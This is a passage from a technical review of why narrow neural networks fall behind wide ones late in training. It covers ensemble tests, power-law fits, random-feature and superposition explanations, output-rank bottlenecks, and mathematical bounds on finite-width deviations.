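The sharpness, however, settled at nearly the same value for every width, and the remaining differences shrank as training continued. The sharpness can agree across widths when the NTK does not because, under the cross-entropy loss used here, it depends on how confident the predictions are as well as on the NTK. The best learning rate was also the same for all the widths, but under the NTK parameterization both it and the sharpness changed with width. Noci and colleagues argue that people can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one because the sharpness is consistent across widths. Their evidence is a correlation across several parameterizations and the known role of sharpness in limiting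 the size of a stable step. Their argument would explain why the best learning rate for a narrow network can still suit a wide one long after their losses have diverged.

### Averaging does not make narrow networks wide

To find out how much of the late gap came from random initialization, Vyas and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks of the same width. Cross-entropy does not split exactly into variance and bias as the squared loss does, so they counted the drop in loss from averaging as variance and the rest of the gap as bias.

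At large widths, averaging and further widening both made almost no difference. At narrow widths, averaging helped, but the variance it removed was much smaller than the remaining bias. A single wide network had lower loss than an ensemble of narrower ones. The bias was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

The ensembles were small, with four networks at each width for Wikitext-103. But averaging four networks should already remove about three quarters of the variance, so averaging an unlimited number would lower the loss further by only a third of the reduction from averaging four. That is too little to close a gap several times as large as the variance. On ImageNet, Vyas and colleagues compared ensembles of three, four and five networks and found nearly identical losses at every width.

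This agrees with the slower learning of the averaged networks on CIFAR-10. In both cases, narrow networks share a disadvantage that does not depend on their initial weights. Vyas and colleagues attribute it mainly to kernels that place more of the task in slowly learned modes. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) concludes that, in practice, ensembles help but widening helps more. Earlier studies recommended averaging several medium-sized networks, but they mostly used small fixed datasets, where variance caused more of the error.

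The language models in the 2023 experiments were small by later standards. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) repeated the ensemble test on several families of larger models, including Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, each of which provides models that differ only in their random seed. They also trained a family of small models that predict text one character at a time. For each model size, they measured how much averaging reduced the loss and estimated how much reducible loss remained.

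The part of the reducible loss that averaging removed scaled with the number of parameters to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. The remaining part fell faster in every family, with exponents between −0.17 and −0.33. For Delphi, ten times as many parameters reduced the removable part by 37 percent and the remaining part by 53 percent. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of the reducible loss in larger models, and ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model.

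The remaining loss includes error from limited depth or data as well as finite-width bias. Its exponents also depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The exponents for the removable part don't depend on this estimate, and they show a slower decline than leading-order theory predicts, whether depth is fixed or grows in proportion to width. If variance fell as 1/N, it would fall as the parameter count to the power −0.5 in networks of fixed depth, where the number of parameters grows as N², and to the power of about −0.33 if depth grew in proportion to width.

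Differences in training length probably do not explain the slow decline. In the character-level models, the removable loss changed little with further training once the models had been trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This also suggests that variance contributes little to any widening of the gap late in training.

### A power law with an unexpected exponent

Leading-order theory predicts that the gap to the infinite-width loss at a fixed time is proportional to 1/N, whatever the task. Vyas and colleagues tested this late in training, after two passes over ImageNet and one over Wikitext-103, by fitting

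Loss = C N^(−β) + D,

where D estimates the loss at infinite width and β should equal 1. The formula fitted very well, with R² above 0.99, meaning that it accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in loss between widths. But β differed between the two tasks, and Vyas and colleagues describe the fitted laws as "significantly different" from 1/N. They concluded that corrections around the infinite-width limit do not describe such networks well at late times, and that a new theory would have to produce exponents that depend on the task.

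The exponent was also well above zero, which supports the existence of a limit, since a power law with a positive exponent approaches one as width grows. Shrinking differences between successive widths would not be enough to show this. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also shrink, but their sum grows without bound.

How much the exponent proves is less clear, because the fit has three free constants and only a handful of widths to determine them. Suppose the true gap is

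1/(1 + N/N₀),

where N₀ is some fixed width. For N far above N₀ this is very nearly N₀/N, so leading-order theory is correct in the limit. At N₀ and at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times N₀, the gap is 0.500, 0.333, 0.200, 0.111 and 0.059. A power law with β = 0.54 passes exactly through the values at N₀, 4N₀ and 16N₀ and misses the other two by about 0.01 at most. Its R² is 0.999. It also puts the infinite-width loss 0.067 too low, which is more than the entire remaining gap of the widest network.

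An excellent fit over a sixteenfold range of widths can therefore give an exponent near one half when the true limiting exponent is 1. In this example, both the 1/N term alone and a sum of the first few powers would be badly wrong at the narrower widths. The results of Vyas and colleagues are strong evidence that the leading-order correction is not enough at the widths and training times they studied, but they do not show that the gap would still follow the fitted exponent in much wider networks trained for the same time.

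Using the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit causes a similar difficulty, because it can make narrower networks look closer to the limit than they are. If the gap to the limit falls as N^(−1/2), a network four times as wide as another has half its gap, so the measured distance between them is only half the narrower network's true distance from the limit. If the gap falls as 1/N, the measured distance is three quarters of the true one. The underestimate is therefore larger on tasks where the gap shrinks slowly with width.

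Power laws in width also appear in larger language models. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models to find the best balance between model size and data. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) divides their loss into parts due to width, depth and dataset size, and the width part follows a power law well. The analysis leaves out the 40 runs with the highest losses, which did not lie on the same law. Wider models in this family also tend to be deeper, with depth growing roughly as N^0.67, so the division depends more on the assumed form of the fit than it would in an experiment that varied only width.

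### Repeated data

Offline training changed several of these results. Vyas and colleagues trained networks with repeated passes over CIFAR-200k, a random sample of 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, until the training error was close to zero. They compared the errors on a logarithmic scale. Neither the bias nor the variance in training loss vanished at the largest widths they could train, although both were negligible in online training.

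A logarithmic scale shows ratios, and the ratio of two shrinking errors can keep growing while their difference goes to zero, as in the random-rate example. On test images, both bias and variance approached zero as the networks became wider. The networks fitted the training set almost completely without harming their predictions on new images, a pattern known as benign overfitting.

When Vyas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 20 passes over CIFAR-10, the test error agreed across the larger widths. But when they trained ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional architecture, on ImageNet, the loss curves separated sharply after about 40,000 steps, or five passes, as the networks began to overfit.

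Wrong labels made the overfitting harmful. Vyas and colleagues took 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m and made half of the labels noisy. As the networks memorized these labels, the test error showed a form of double descent, rising for part of training and then falling again. Variance was much larger than with clean labels, and networks of different widths performed very differently. Some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

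One possible reason is that narrow networks learn more slowly and so take longer to memorize the wrong labels. At a given step, they may therefore have an advantage similar to that of early stopping. Vyas and colleagues hypothesize that such reversals between ensembles occur only with repeated data.

Language models can show a similar reversal without deliberately corrupted labels. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan trained transformers of different widths on Wikitext. With 100 million tokens before any repetition, wider models always did better. With only 5 million tokens, used repeatedly, some wider models did worse because they overfitted.

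Scarce data can also make averaging models more effective than widening one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limits language models to 200 million training tokens and estimates how low the loss can go with unlimited computation. Averaging several models, such as two with 300 million parameters each, gave a lower estimated limit than enlarging a single model. Doing both lowered the limit further, to a loss that the baseline method would need about five times as much data to reach.

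Training one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight preserved 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size. The resulting model also had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model trained in the ordinary way, however large. A network of that size could therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training on the same data had found.

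## Why narrow networks fall behind: explanations since 2023

Averaging many narrow networks closes only a small part of their gap with wide networks late in online training, so the main cause must be something that narrow networks share whatever their initial weights. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that narrow networks have kernels less suited to the task, resolve fewer modes, pack their features too tightly or have too restrictive an output layer. These causes can operate together, but each would make the gap depend differently on width, time and task.

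### More of the task in slow modes

Vyas and colleagues looked for the shared disadvantage in the NTK averaged over initializations. Suppose that this averaged kernel determines how an ensemble learns, and that training stays in the kernel regime. The loss on fresh data is then

L(t) = Σ_k c_k exp(−2λ_k t),

where λ_k is the eigenvalue of mode k and c_k is the share of the target in that mode. The 2 appears because the loss is the square of the error. By this formula, narrow networks could be slow because their eigenvalues are smaller or because more of the target lies in modes with small eigenvalues.

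To find out which, they trained lazy networks of depth 3 to fit a quadratic polynomial, using fresh points on a sphere in five dimensions. The eigenvalues of the averaged kernel hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay in modes that are learned slowly. Training with the averaged kernel closely reproduced the ensembles' loss curves.

A small difference in alignment can produce a gap that opens late. In an example with two modes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, a wide network has 95 percent of the target in the fast mode and 5 percent in the slow one, while a narrow network has 90 and 10 percent. Both losses start at 1. At t = 1 they are 0.170 and 0.204, a ratio of 1.2. At t = 10 the fast mode contributes almost nothing, and the losses are 0.0068 and 0.0135, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio then stays at 2 because only the slow mode is left. It would keep growing only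 if there were a long series of ever slower modes, with the mismatch increasing towards the slow end.

The polynomial test is hard to interpret because its symmetry rules out this kind of mismatch in an exact average. The inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction, so the kernel averaged over all initializations has none either. Its modes are therefore the same at every width, and the whole target lies in modes that share one eigenvalue. If the initial weights were Gaussian, the measured mismatch must come from the limited number of networks averaged or inputs used. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be variance that averaging did not remove.

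Natural images have no such symmetry, so the second test is more informative. Vyas and colleagues averaged the final NTKs of their ResNet-18 networks at each width on CIFAR-5m, then calculated how gradient descent with that fixed kernel would learn the labels from scratch. Learning was slightly faster with the kernels of wider networks. The kernels' eigenvalues again agreed closely across widths, but the share of the task in the leading modes differed noticeably.

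This check used kernels from the end of training, so it does not show when the mismatch arose. It also used the task on which the widths differed least, and strong feature learning could reduce the mismatch in the simpler networks. The spectral account identifies where narrow networks learn more slowly, but it does not predict how much more slowly they should learn at a given width.

### A limit on the number of modes

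Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan make such a prediction in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. The target function is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width NTK. Their model of a finite network has N features, each a random mixture of all the eigenfunctions, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. N is the width of a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay fixed. For a deep network in the kernel regime, N is closer to the number of parameters, because every parameter supplies a feature.

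Suppose mode k contributes k^(−a) to the initial loss and has eigenvalue k^(−b). (Here a and b describe the task and the kernel. They are not the two fitted exponents of the previous section.) The main results then follow from a short argument:

- Training learns mode k in a time of about k^b, so by time t it has learned the modes up to about t^(1/b). The slower modes together leave a loss of about t^(−(a−1)/b).
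- N features span only N dimensions, so they can resolve about N modes. However long training lasts, the modes beyond that leave a loss of about N^(−(a−1)).
- The two losses are equal when t^(1/b) = N. A network therefore departs from the infinite-width curve near a time of order N^b.

With a = 1.5, b = 1.25 and all constants set to 1, a network with 100 features levels off at about t = 320, with a loss of 0.1. One with 1,000 features follows the infinite-width curve until about t = 5,600, then levels off at a loss of 0.032.

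The full calculation gives the same exponent for time as the short argument, and an exponent of min{a − 1, 2b} for the number of features. The 2b arises because even the modes before N are not learned completely. After unlimited training, the fraction of the error left in mode k is roughly 1/(1 + (N/k)^b), which is a half for mode N and about 5 percent for mode N/10 when b = 1.25. On a very easy task, with a − 1 above 2b, the small errors left in the first few modes add up to more than the error in all the modes beyond N. Natural data are rarely that easy, so the short argument usually gives the right exponent.

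The model also explains how a gap can start out proportional to 1/N and end with an exponent that depends on the task. While t is well below N^b, finite N slows every mode by a fraction proportional to k*/N, where k* is the number of modes learned so far. The slowdown at a given time is therefore proportional to 1/N on any task. For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, this makes the gap grow as t^0.4/N while the infinite-width loss falls as t^(−0.4). When k* approaches N, learning stops. The remaining loss is the part of the target beyond mode N, which shrinks with N at a rate that depends on the task. Simulations with these values of a and b showed an early gap proportional to 1/N and a final loss proportional to N^(−1/2).

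Averaging networks cannot remove this limit. Suppose there are M modes, all learned equally fast, and each network has N = M/2 features and is trained to the end. Each network learns only the part of the target that lies in its own random half of the dimensions, which leaves a loss of 0.5. Averaging two networks lowers the loss to 0.375. Averaging infinitely many recovers half of every component of the target, which still leaves a loss of 0.25, while a single network with all M features reaches zero.

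This mechanism differs from the one Vyas and colleagues proposed. In the random-feature model, the kernel averaged over initializations equals the infinite-width kernel, so the modes of the two kernels align perfectly. The bias arises because each network's error persists in the directions where its own kernel is weak, and a calculation with the averaged kernel omits this correlation between error and kernel.

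The evidence is mixed on which mechanism matters more. The averaged kernel reproduced the ensembles in the polynomial test, which suggests the correlation was unimportant there. But for the lazy networks of Atanasov and colleagues, averaging kernels worked much better than averaging predictions, which suggests the correlation can be large.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan tested the model on wide residual networks that learned to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5m. The eigenvalues of the initial NTK fell roughly as k^(−2.0), and the part of the task beyond mode k fell as k^(−0.15). With these two exponents, the model correctly predicted how the loss of linearized networks falls with computation. The exponents also imply that halving the final loss would take about 100 times as many features. Networks that learned features improved much faster with computation than the model predicted,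 so the model needed to let features change.

### What feature learning changes

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) let the N features train as well. The result depends on whether the task is hard for the initial kernel, meaning here that a − 1 < b. Representing the target of a hard task exactly with the initial infinite-width features would take weights whose squares sum to infinity. Real datasets are usually hard in this sense.

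On hard tasks, the kernel keeps growing as a power of training time, so training reaches slow modes sooner. The table compares the two regimes for hard tasks, with numbers for a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. The departure times come from setting the time and width terms equal.

| | Kernel regime | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width loss | t^(−(a−1)/b) = t^(−0.40) | t^(−2(a−1)/(a−1+b)) = t^(−0.57) |
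| Departure time | N^b = N^1.25 | N^((a−1+b)/2) = N^0.875 |
| Final loss | N^(−(a−1)) = N^(−0.5) | N^(−0.5) |

Feature learning therefore speeds up training but does not lower the exponent that relates a network's size to the loss at which it plateaus, so the network reaches its limit earlier. For N = 1,000, the departure time drops from about 5,600 to about 420.

On easier tasks, feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponents. The main effect of finite size is then a term of order t^(−(1−1/b))/N, and the part of the target beyond mode N matters only much later. This may be why studies of simple tasks often found corrections proportional to 1/N.

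The predicted exponents for training time matched the results well for deep networks fitting functions on a circle and for networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks followed the prediction at first and then improved faster than predicted.

The prediction for width is less secure. Bordelon and colleagues required the learned features to remain combinations of the initial N features, because otherwise their model could fit the whole target even with N = 1. A real network can develop features outside that set, so the unchanged exponent partly reflects this assumption. The experiments on images tested how the loss depends on time, not on width.

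### When the data repeat

In the random-feature model with a fixed training set of P examples, examples and features play almost symmetric roles. P examples resolve about P modes, so in the kernel regime the data become limiting at a time of order P^b, just as the features do at a time of order N^b. If P is much smaller than N, the data limit comes first, and widening the network hardly improves the test loss.

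A model with fewer features than training examples cannot fit all the examples. When a model has more features than examples, its training loss eventually falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on N. The ratio between the training losses of two wide networks can therefore grow without bound even while their test losses match. Vyas and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained on repeated images with clean labels.

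The gap between test and training loss also grows gradually. It starts at order 1/P, where P is the dataset size, and later follows a power of P that depends on the task, so a larger dataset delays overfitting. The test loss can rise after reaching its minimum, in which case stopping early helps.

These results describe networks with fixed features. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025), Montanari and Urbani studied large networks with one hidden layer and found that feature learning and overfitting happen on separate timescales. If the same is true of deeper networks, they go through a period when they have learned useful features but have hardly begun to memorize the training set. Comparing widths during that period should give results similar to those from online training. A later comparison may instead measure how much each network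 has memorized.

### Features that share dimensions

In the random-feature model, N features can resolve only about N modes. But a layer of width N can represent far more than N concepts if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one concept also slightly activates others.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this trade-off in a small model that compresses a long list of numbers into N numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Each entry stands for a concept. Most entries are zero at any one time, and some concepts occur more often than others. Liu, Liu and Gore controlled how many concepts the model represented by changing the strength of weight decay.

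With strong weight decay, the model represented only the most frequent concepts, and the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If frequency falls with rank k as k^(−α), with α above 1, this total is about N^(−(α−1)). The random-feature model has the same kind of sum, and the exponent again depends on the data.

With a term that pushed every concept's vector towards length 1 instead of weight decay, the model represented all the concepts in overlapping directions. The squared error that one concept causes in another is proportional to their squared overlap. Two random directions in N dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/N, and even the best arrangement of many more than N directions leaves some pair with a squared overlap of about 1/N or more. The loss was therefore close to 1/N for a wide range of frequency distributions. The exponent rose above 1 only when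 frequencies fell off very steeply, with α above about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer has a vector for each token, and the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/N. They found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as N^(−0.91 ± 0.04), and they inferred an exponent of −0.88 for the Chinchilla models.

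The larger models in these families were also deeper, so the measured exponent includes the effect of depth. Liu and colleagues argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts to the loss in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

Their account also leaves out training time. They trained the small models until the loss stopped improving and did not study how it fell during training. Interference could still produce a late gap if larger errors hide it early in training, but the model does not predict when the gap would appear.

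### The rank of the output layer

In a language model, the last layer multiplies the final N features by a matrix to give a logit for each of V possible tokens. V is usually tens of thousands, while N is a few thousand at most. A table of logits for every context and every token therefore has rank at most N, however good the layers below are. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, connected it to a decline in small models late in training. They examined the Pythia models, trained on 300 billion tokens, and found that loss on text from the training collection eventually rose in models with up to 410 million parameters. The final losses of these models were on average about 8 percent higher than a scaling law fitted to larger models predicted. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a test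 of science questions fell from 79.6 percent at its best checkpoint to 73.4 percent at the end of training.

The decline coincided with a change in the output layer. Its singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction, first became nearly equal, and then one direction abruptly came to dominate. This did not happen in the larger models.

Godey and colleagues tested the effect of rank directly by freezing several pretrained models and training new output layers of limited rank. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. A low-rank output layer can therefore hurt performance even when the model's features are good. But the experiment does not show that low rank caused the decline in the Pythia models, and a fixed limit on rank would by itself make the loss level off rather than rise.

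In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) argued that the main harm occurs during training. They proved that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. But during training, the gradient with respect to the logits has V components, and only its projection onto N dimensions passes back to the other layers. In five families of language models, this projection removed 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm.

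In one experiment, eight models with about 2 billion parameters each had the same main network of width 4,096, but the rank of their output layers varied from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher-rank output layers always learned faster. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the rank-32 model, which had trained on about 11 billion. The loss curves were clearly separated throughout training, whereas those of networks that differ in width tend to coincide at first.

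Lowering the rank of the output layer restricts both the model's predictions and the gradient passed to the layers below. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects by keeping the full output layer and limiting only the rank of that gradient. In a model of width 96 with 8,192 tokens, halving the rank of the gradient raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.180. Most of the larger increase therefore came from restricting the predictions or from other changes to the output layer.

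The part of the gradient that does not pass back is also useful, because it trains the output layer. When Murugan removed it from that layer's updates in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63. Adding thousands of output tokens that were never correct increased the ratio of V to N sixteenfold but did not slow learning.

Murugan also offered an alternative explanation for a failure in Godey and Artzi's experiments. They trained a network on sequences that each repeat a single random symbol, and it failed to learn this trivial pattern when there were 131,072 symbols. By their count, each symbol occurred about 300 times, but if each sequence had 64 positions, as Murugan assumes, those occurrences came from only about five independent sequences per symbol. In a simpler version of the task, Murugan's model learned perfectly from 128 sequences of length 1 per symbol but reached only 27 percent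 accuracy from two sequences of length 64 per symbol.

Murugan's language models had at most about 2 million parameters, so gradient compression may matter more at larger scales. For now, the evidence that low rank limits a model's predictions is stronger than the evidence that it harms the training of the layers below.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test would keep the architecture and training method fixed and change only the difficulty of the data. This changes the exponent of the late gap in the random-feature model, but under strong superposition the exponent should stay near 1. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends the superposition explanation into a general hypothesis that details of data and architecture change the coefficients of current scaling laws but not their exponents.

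The different exponents that Vyas and colleagues fitted for ImageNet and Wikitext-103 favour the random-feature model, but only weakly, because the architectures differed too.

An exponent near 1 would not be enough to identify superposition, because the leading finite-width correction is also proportional to 1/N. Averaging the outputs of networks with different initial weights could help. If the networks arrange their concepts in unrelated ways, averaging should cancel much of the interference but leave the loss from unresolved modes. Vyas and colleagues found that averaging had only a small benefit, which counts against unrelated interference as the main cause. Interference could still matter if networks learn similar overlaps, as they might for words with related meanings.

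Researchers could also check a prediction of the random-feature model before training a network for long. In the kernel regime, the initial NTK and the targets determine a and b. These two values determine how the loss falls with time, when each network departs from the infinite-width curve, and how its final loss depends on N. Measuring all three would test the model much more strictly than fitting a power law to the final losses. With feature learning, the departure should come earlier, but the final loss should keep the same exponent. If that exponent also improved, real networks would be overcoming the limit set by their initial features.

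The output-rank explanation is the easiest to isolate, because it applies only when a model has more possible outputs than its final layer has dimensions. A model that reads and predicts single bytes has only 256 possible outputs, so rank cannot limit it once its width exceeds 256. If narrow and wide versions of such a model still diverged late in training, the gap would need another explanation. Image classifiers already provide some evidence for another cause. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, yet narrow networks learned it more slowly than wide ones even after averaging. Output rank cannot explain that difference, though it may add to the gap in language models.

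## How fast can the gap grow? Bounds from 2018 to 2026

The random-feature model predicts when a narrow network will fall behind a wide one, but only under simplifying assumptions. Mathematicians have also looked for upper bounds, which guarantee that the gap stays below a certain size for a given width and training time. Most of these bounds are for networks with one hidden layer.

### Neurons as particles

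Take a network whose output is the average of its neurons, f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x), where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i. With the squared loss and very small steps, gradient descent moves each neuron according to

duᵢ/dt = ∇A(uᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ ∇R(uᵢ, uⱼ).

Here A(u) is the average of yφ(u·x) over the data, R(u, v) is the average of φ(u·x)φ(v·x), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to uᵢ. The first term pulls a neuron towards directions that match the target. The second pushes it away from directions that other neurons already cover. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) describes the neurons as acting like particles in a field that depends on the positions of all of them.

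At infinite width, the distribution of neurons follows a deterministic path. In a network with N neurons, they start as independent draws but affect one another from the first step. Propagation of chaos means that they still behave almost like independent draws from the infinite-width distribution ("chaos" here refers to independence, not unpredictable motion).

### The Grönwall bound

We can compare the two networks by giving each neuron a twin that starts in the same place but moves in the infinite-width field. The twins do not interact, so they remain independent draws from the infinite-width distribution. Their average output differs from the infinite-width output only by a sampling error, whose square is of order 1/N. The rest of the gap comes from the distance between each neuron and its twin.

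This distance grows for two reasons. A field made by N twins differs from the infinite-width field by some ε of order 1/√N. And once the neurons have moved away from their twins, they feel different forces and also exert different forces on one another. If each of these effects changes a neuron's velocity by at most ℓ per unit of displacement, the largest distance δ obeys

dδ/dt ≤ 2ℓδ + ε, and therefore δ(t) ≤ (ε/2ℓ)(exp(2ℓt) − 1).

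The second step is to apply Grönwall's inequality. Squaring the resulting bound gives an output gap of order exp(4ℓt)/N, or exp(T)/N if T measures time in units of 1/(4ℓ). Mei, Montanari and Nguyen used an estimate of this kind in 2018, as Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) describe in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*.

The guarantee lasts only for a time proportional to log N, where N is the network's width. If the constants are 1 and the squared gap must be at most 0.01, the guarantee holds until T = 4.6 for a width of 10,000 and until T = 9.2 for a width of 1,000,000. Reaching T = 20 would take 49 billion neurons, and T = 100 would take about 10⁴⁵.

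The bound is so weak because it treats every neuron as if it were always in the most unstable position possible. Actual deviations can behave very differently, as in the kernel regime, where the leading-order scatter in the error for a single mode rises and then shrinks.

### Adding noise

Adding random Gaussian noise to every weight at each step, a method called mean-field Langevin dynamics, can stop the exponential growth. If the noise makes displacements decay at a rate α, then dδ/dt ≤ −αδ + ε, and δ never exceeds ε/α. This bound is uniform in time, meaning it holds however long training lasts. The proofs usually rely on a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that the distribution of weights approaches equilibrium exponentially fast.

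Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics*, proved a bound that is uniform in time for noisy training with momentum. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) improved the bound on the finite-width error by requiring the inequality to hold for each neuron while the others are held fixed.

However, α can be extremely small. Accurate learning needs weak noise, and weak noise rarely carries a neuron over a barrier in the loss. In physics, the typical waiting time grows as the exponential of the ratio of the barrier's height to the noise strength. A ratio of 10 gives a wait of about 22,000 units of time, and a ratio of 20 gives about 490 million. Glasgow and colleagues conclude that the log-Sobolev assumption replaces an exponentially large width with an exponentially long running time.

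### Taking the width to infinity first

Another approach is to study the deviations only in the limit as the number of hidden neurons, N, becomes large. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) proved a central limit theorem for networks with one hidden layer trained by stochastic gradient descent. They showed that the deviation of the neurons from their infinite-width distribution, multiplied by √N, approaches a definite random process as N grows.

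Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues then bounded these scaled deviations late in training. Under several alternative sets of conditions, they proved that the mean squared deviation in the output, averaged over a long time, is at most the error from drawing N fresh neurons from the final infinite-width distribution. This average stays within the bound because gradient descent counteracts deviations in the output. If the infinite-width network fits a fixed training set and its loss falls faster than t^(−4), the scaled deviation on the training inputs vanishes on average.

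They also trained networks of width 128 to 2,048 to imitate a network with two neurons. With only 32 training examples and no regularization, the variance between initializations on those examples fell below 10⁻⁸ within 1,000 steps. When they trained on the exact average loss over all inputs, the variance stayed close to proportional to 1/N for roughly the first 1,000 steps, then fell faster in the narrower networks.

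The theorem holds for all times, but only because N goes to infinity before t does. Suppose the output gap contained a term t²/N. Multiplying it by √N gives t²/√N, which vanishes at any fixed time as N grows, so the term would not appear in the central limit theorem. But in a network of width 10,000, the original term would reach 1 at t = 100, so a guarantee for a particular network has to bound such terms.

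### Following the error of each neuron

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna obtained a bound for finite N without adding noise. They studied networks whose incoming weights stay on the unit sphere and whose output weights are fixed. The target is itself a network with a finite number of "teacher" neurons. Instead of using one worst-case rate, they followed the displacement δᵢ of each neuron from its twin, which they call the coupling error:

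dδᵢ/dt = Mᵢδᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ + εᵢ.

The local Hessian Mᵢ describes how neuron i's velocity depends on its own position. It shrinks errors where the loss landscape is convex and can enlarge them where it is not. The interaction Hessian Hᵢⱼ describes how displacing neuron j changes the force on neuron i. The last term εᵢ contains sampling errors of order 1/√N and 1/√P for P training examples, plus terms quadratic in the displacements.

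On its own, the interaction term can only reduce the mean squared displacement, but it also spreads errors between neurons. Suppose a neuron's error grows tenfold while the neuron leaves a flat region of the landscape, and some of this error passes to a second neuron that is about to leave. If the second neuron enlarges it tenfold again, and many more do the same in turn, the total error can grow exponentially even though no single neuron amplifies errors very much.

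Glasgow and colleagues rule this out with three main conditions:

- **Worst-case stability:** a small displacement of any one neuron grows by at most a power of the input dimension D and the training time T.
- **Average stability:** when one neuron is displaced, the error it passes to neurons still far from every teacher is, on average, at most of order 1/T.
- **Local strong convexity:** near a teacher neuron, displacements shrink at a rate at least proportional to the square root of the remaining loss.

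Average stability alone would allow errors to grow by a factor of about exp(√T), which is 22,000 for T = 100. Local strong convexity reduces the growth to a power of T. The proof also requires the teacher neurons to be interchangeable under the symmetries of the problem, and it limits either their number or the complexity of the activation function.

Under these conditions, the distance between the finite and infinite-width distributions of neurons is at most

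poly(D, t)/min(√N, √P),

where poly(D, t) is some polynomial. The distance is the average amount by which one would have to move the neurons to turn one distribution into the other. Small displacements imply a small gap in output, so a width that grows as a power of the training time is enough.

### Learning a single direction

Glasgow and colleagues applied the theorem to single-index models, whose targets depend on the input only through its component along one hidden direction. Let α now be a neuron's alignment with that direction. For random initial weights, α is typically about 1/√D, so it is very small in high dimensions. While it is small,

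dα/dt ≈ α^(k*−1).

The information exponent k* is the order of the lowest Hermite polynomial in the target. A larger k* makes the landscape flatter at the start of training, so the neurons take longer to align.

The instability of a neuron is the derivative of its velocity with respect to α, which is (k* − 1)/α times the velocity itself. A slow neuron is therefore also a stable one. Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance. Integrating it over time shows that a small displacement grows by a factor of

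(final α / initial α)^(k*−1).

For k* = 4 and D = 100, α rises from 0.1 to about 1, so a displacement grows about a thousandfold. If the simple equation held all the way to α = 1, this rise would take about 50 units of time. Growth at the largest instability, 3, throughout that time would give a factor of more than 10⁶⁴.

Average stability holds because the neurons start with different alignments and leave the flat region at different times, so few are moving quickly at any moment. Neurons still far from the hidden direction also point in scattered directions and barely affect one another. This argument fails for k* = 2, where the neurons all leave at about the same time.

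When k* is at least 4, the theorem gives a training time of order D^((k*−2)/2) to reach a fixed error. The paper's introduction gives the looser figure D^(k*/2). The number of examples needed depends on k* rather than the full degree of the target, which can be an advantage over the kernel regime when that degree is much larger than k*.

However, the theorem requires N to be at least D^(13k*) and P at least D^(11k*). With D = 32 and k* = 4, that is about 10⁷⁸ neurons and 10⁶⁶ examples. The theorem shows that a power of D is enough, but the power actually needed is probably far smaller.

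### Simulations where the conditions fail

In simulations, Glasgow and colleagues compared networks of width 4,096 to 32,768 with one of width 65,536. Each smaller network started as a subset of the widest one and trained on the same data in the same order, which let them follow matching neurons. They looked for targets on which propagation of chaos would fail.

| Target | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|
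| One direction, with a matching activation function | None |
| One direction, with a mismatched activation function | Local strong convexity, symmetry |
| Teacher neurons spread around a circle | Local strong convexity |
| Six random teacher neurons | Symmetry |
| Product of four ±1 inputs | Symmetry, possibly average stability |
| The same product plus one of its inputs | Symmetry, average stability |

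They did not find one. On every target, the squared output gap fell at least as fast as 1/N once the networks were wide enough, and it shrank almost steadily during training. The average displacement between matching neurons grew roughly in proportion to time, so the outputs could get closer while the neurons moved apart. These tests suggest that the conditions are stronger than necessary, but they used inputs with only 32 or 64 dimensions and did not systematically test how the gap depends on dimension or training time.

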